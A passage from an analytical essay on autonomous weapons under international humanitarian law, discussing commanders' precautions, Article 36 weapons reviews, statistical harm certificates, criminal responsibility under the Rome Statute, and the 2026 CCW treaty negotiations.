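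A learned policy works much like a large set of instructions given in advance. Good test results are evidence that the instructions are good, but in the ICRC's view, even excellent instructions may not fulfill all of the commander's duty of precaution.

The ICRC says that choosing an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a commander from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. If an autonomous weapon strikes too fast for anyone to intervene, and a slower one would let an operator check for civilians, the commander may have to use the slower one. This may not apply if the slower weapon would cause more harm or arrive too late.

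Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti made a more demanding argument in *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare* (2016). They compared a state at war to a public authority, which must consider individual cases when it exercises power over people. An official who decides housing applications may follow a general policy but must remain willing to consider an exception. In their view, an autonomous weapon only carries out discretion that people exercised in advance, so it cannot properly reconsider when an unforeseen case arises. A better certificate would not answer this objection, because even a weapon that never made a mistake would kill people whose individual cases nobody had considered.

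The argument depends on whether a state owes foreigners in a war zone duties like those a housing office owes applicants. The law of armed conflict is not written in those terms, although Article 57 assigns several precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Soldiers also act on decisions that others made in advance. A gunner who returns fire under standing orders may have only seconds to think about the people nearby.

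The strength of Lieblich and Benvenisti's objection therefore depends heavily on where and for how long the weapon is used. An officer who switches on a ship's defences for 30 seconds against incoming missiles can consider almost everything the defences might hit. The objection is much stronger when an officer releases a weapon over a city for a week, because there is far more it might hit than the officer can consider.

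### The case for relying on tested weapons

Commanders already depend on test results. An artillery officer uses data on how widely shells scatter without repeating the tests, and cannot recall a shell after firing it. A defender of certification can ask why a tested policy should be different, and can also point out that the law requires only feasible precautions. If enemy jamming makes live video impossible and no other weapon can reach the target, the lack of video does not by itself put the commander in breach.

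American policy combines testing with human judgement. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though it does not require someone to approve every strike. It also requires realistic testing, with further testing after changes to the system. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or seek further instructions.

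According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, American delegates in Geneva resisted a stricter international standard in March 2026 by refusing the term "human control" and proposing "good faith human judgement and care" instead. They argued that existing law did not require fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control", and that these could unnecessarily restrict legitimate military capabilities.

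The artillery comparison is only partly convincing. Shell scatter depends mainly on the gun, the ammunition and the weather, which an officer can measure or allow for, and the officer chooses the target. The breach rate of a weapon that selects its own targets also depends on who and what is nearby. In AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the ICRC contrasts such weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable. The contrast is weaker for a weapon that fires only at missiles approaching a warship in empty seas, because it can be tested in conditions close to those in which it will be used.

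The duty to choose the means of attack carefully can even be a reason to use an autonomous weapon, if it causes less harm than the alternatives. Average harm is useful evidence for that comparison if it was measured on missions like the one planned. If nine tenths of the test missions took place in open country and one tenth near towns, the average would be weaker evidence for a mission near a town.

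| Expected deaths per mission | Autonomous weapon | Guided missile |
|---|---|---|
| Open country | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Near towns | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Average over all tests | 0.5 | 0.74 |

The autonomous weapon has the better overall certificate, and a commander in open country would have good reason to choose it. But near a town, it would kill about twice as many people as the missile. If both were feasible there and offered a similar advantage, the duty to minimize harm would favor the missile.

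*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), groups controls on autonomous weapons into limits on the weapon's use, controls on its environment and human supervision. A commander who loses one kind of control can sometimes compensate with another. If jamming prevents supervision, for example, the commander could shorten the mission from two hours to ten minutes and send the weapon only where no civilians are present. These are precautions for a particular attack, and the certificate helps the commander choose them if it includes results for short missions in areas without civilians.

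### What a weapons review can certify

The review that Article 36 requires takes place long before any commander activates the weapon. According to the ICRC, reviewers must be satisfied that the weapon is lawful in its normal or expected use, which they can judge only if they can understand, predict and explain how it behaves.

A certificate of average harm could contribute to this review but not settle it. A weapon that averages one death per mission might be lawful in open country but unlawful in towns, so the reviewers could approve it only for certain targets, areas and durations. These restrictions would be more useful to the commander than a single average, because the commander can check before activation whether the mission falls within them.

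Approval also depends on the weapon staying the same. The ICRC says states must review a weapon again if a modification, including one that comes from machine learning, alters how it works or what effects it has. A weapon that keeps learning in the field could therefore need a new review after an update changes which targets it selects. The ICRC considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature if users cannot understand or predict what it will do, and is especially concerned about weapons whose behaviour can change during an attack.

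It may even be unclear what counts as part of the weapon. In September 2026, the expert group in Geneva adopted a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems that covers weapons and technological components "operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that this could cover sensors and analysis software in a network, even though they were not built for a particular weapon. States might then have to review those components under Article 36 too. The components that find, check and strike a target may also change from one attack to the next.

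A network with five sensors, four analysis programs and three launchers has 60 possible combinations, which makes it hard to test. If testers divide 3,000 trials equally among them, each combination gets 50, and 50 trials without a breach show only that the combination's breach rate is at most about 5.8%. The 0.1% bound applies to the network as a whole, provided armed forces use the combinations in the same proportions as the testers did.

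The ICRC considers thorough weapon reviews essential but insufficient, partly because states disagree about which limits existing law imposes. Two states could review the same weapon in good faith and approve it for different uses.

### Criminal responsibility

In international armed conflicts, the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court punishes a disproportionate attack only if the attacker knows that the harm will be clearly excessive. Under Article 30, a person knows of a consequence if they are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events", which judges at the court have interpreted as virtual certainty.

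A certificate will often help the defence, because a commander who used the weapon in tested conditions and had no sign of a problem would hardly have known that a disaster would follow. But test records can also help the prosecution. Suppose they show that the weapon does not hold fire beside open markets, and a commander activates it knowing that the only target is beside a crowded one. That commander could not defend the decision by pointing to the weapon's low average harm across other missions.

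Averages also mean that the people who approve a weapon can be more certain that it will carry out excessive attacks than the people who activate it. In the four-opportunity example, a quarter of missions offered an unlawful target, D, and the weapon attacked it one time in ten. Each activation therefore had only a 2.5% chance of leading to an excessive attack, too low for a commander to know that one would follow. Over 1,000 activations, about 25 such attacks would be expected, and the chance of avoiding them all is less than one in ten billion. The official who approved the weapon for 1,000 missions could be practically certain that excessive attacks would occur, without personally launching any.

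Article 25 of the statute might close part of this gap, because it holds a person responsible for a crime committed through someone else who is not criminally responsible. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the official had the necessary control over the attacks and knew their harm would be clearly excessive.

Command responsibility under Article 28 uses a lower standard of knowledge. A military commander can be liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commander should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures. But those forces must have committed a crime. A weapon cannot commit one, so its excessive strike does not make the commander liable under Article 28 if the person who activated it lacked the required knowledge. The rule would apply more easily to a general who ignored reports that an officer kept deliberately activating the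 weapon beside crowded markets.

A state can be responsible for a violation even if no one is convicted. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it.

### The treaty talks of 2026

New rules could specify what commanders and testers must do. States have discussed such rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Its group of governmental experts spent three years drafting elements for a possible agreement. An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), included wording on limiting the types of targets and the duration, area and number of engagements. Under the draft, states would also refrain from making or acquiring weapons that could not be used lawfully.

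According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft under negotiation no longer restricted autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The ICRC wanted that restriction back, along with a ban on weapons that target people. The draft did include testing in realistic and varied conditions, and it required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable.

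The chair had removed the paragraph on making and acquiring unlawful weapons by 3 September. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session, the chair explains that some delegations objected to "shall" because it sounded like treaty language. Replacing it with "should" risked weakening existing obligations, so the chair left the matter for possible future negotiations.

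The group adopted its final report by consensus at the end of that week. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and its restrictions on systems that cannot comply. But the final text no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia, the United States and other states for weakening provisions that had wide support.

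In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair says the report's safety measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects "in different circumstances". A certificate with one average for all missions would not provide that understanding. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye gave a narrower reading, saying that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control.

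The report is not binding, and the review conference that ended on 21 November 2026 did not turn it into binding limits on use. AP reported that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules, but that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group will develop an instrument over two years and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee resolution. Any party to the convention can still block a binding agreement under its consensus rule.
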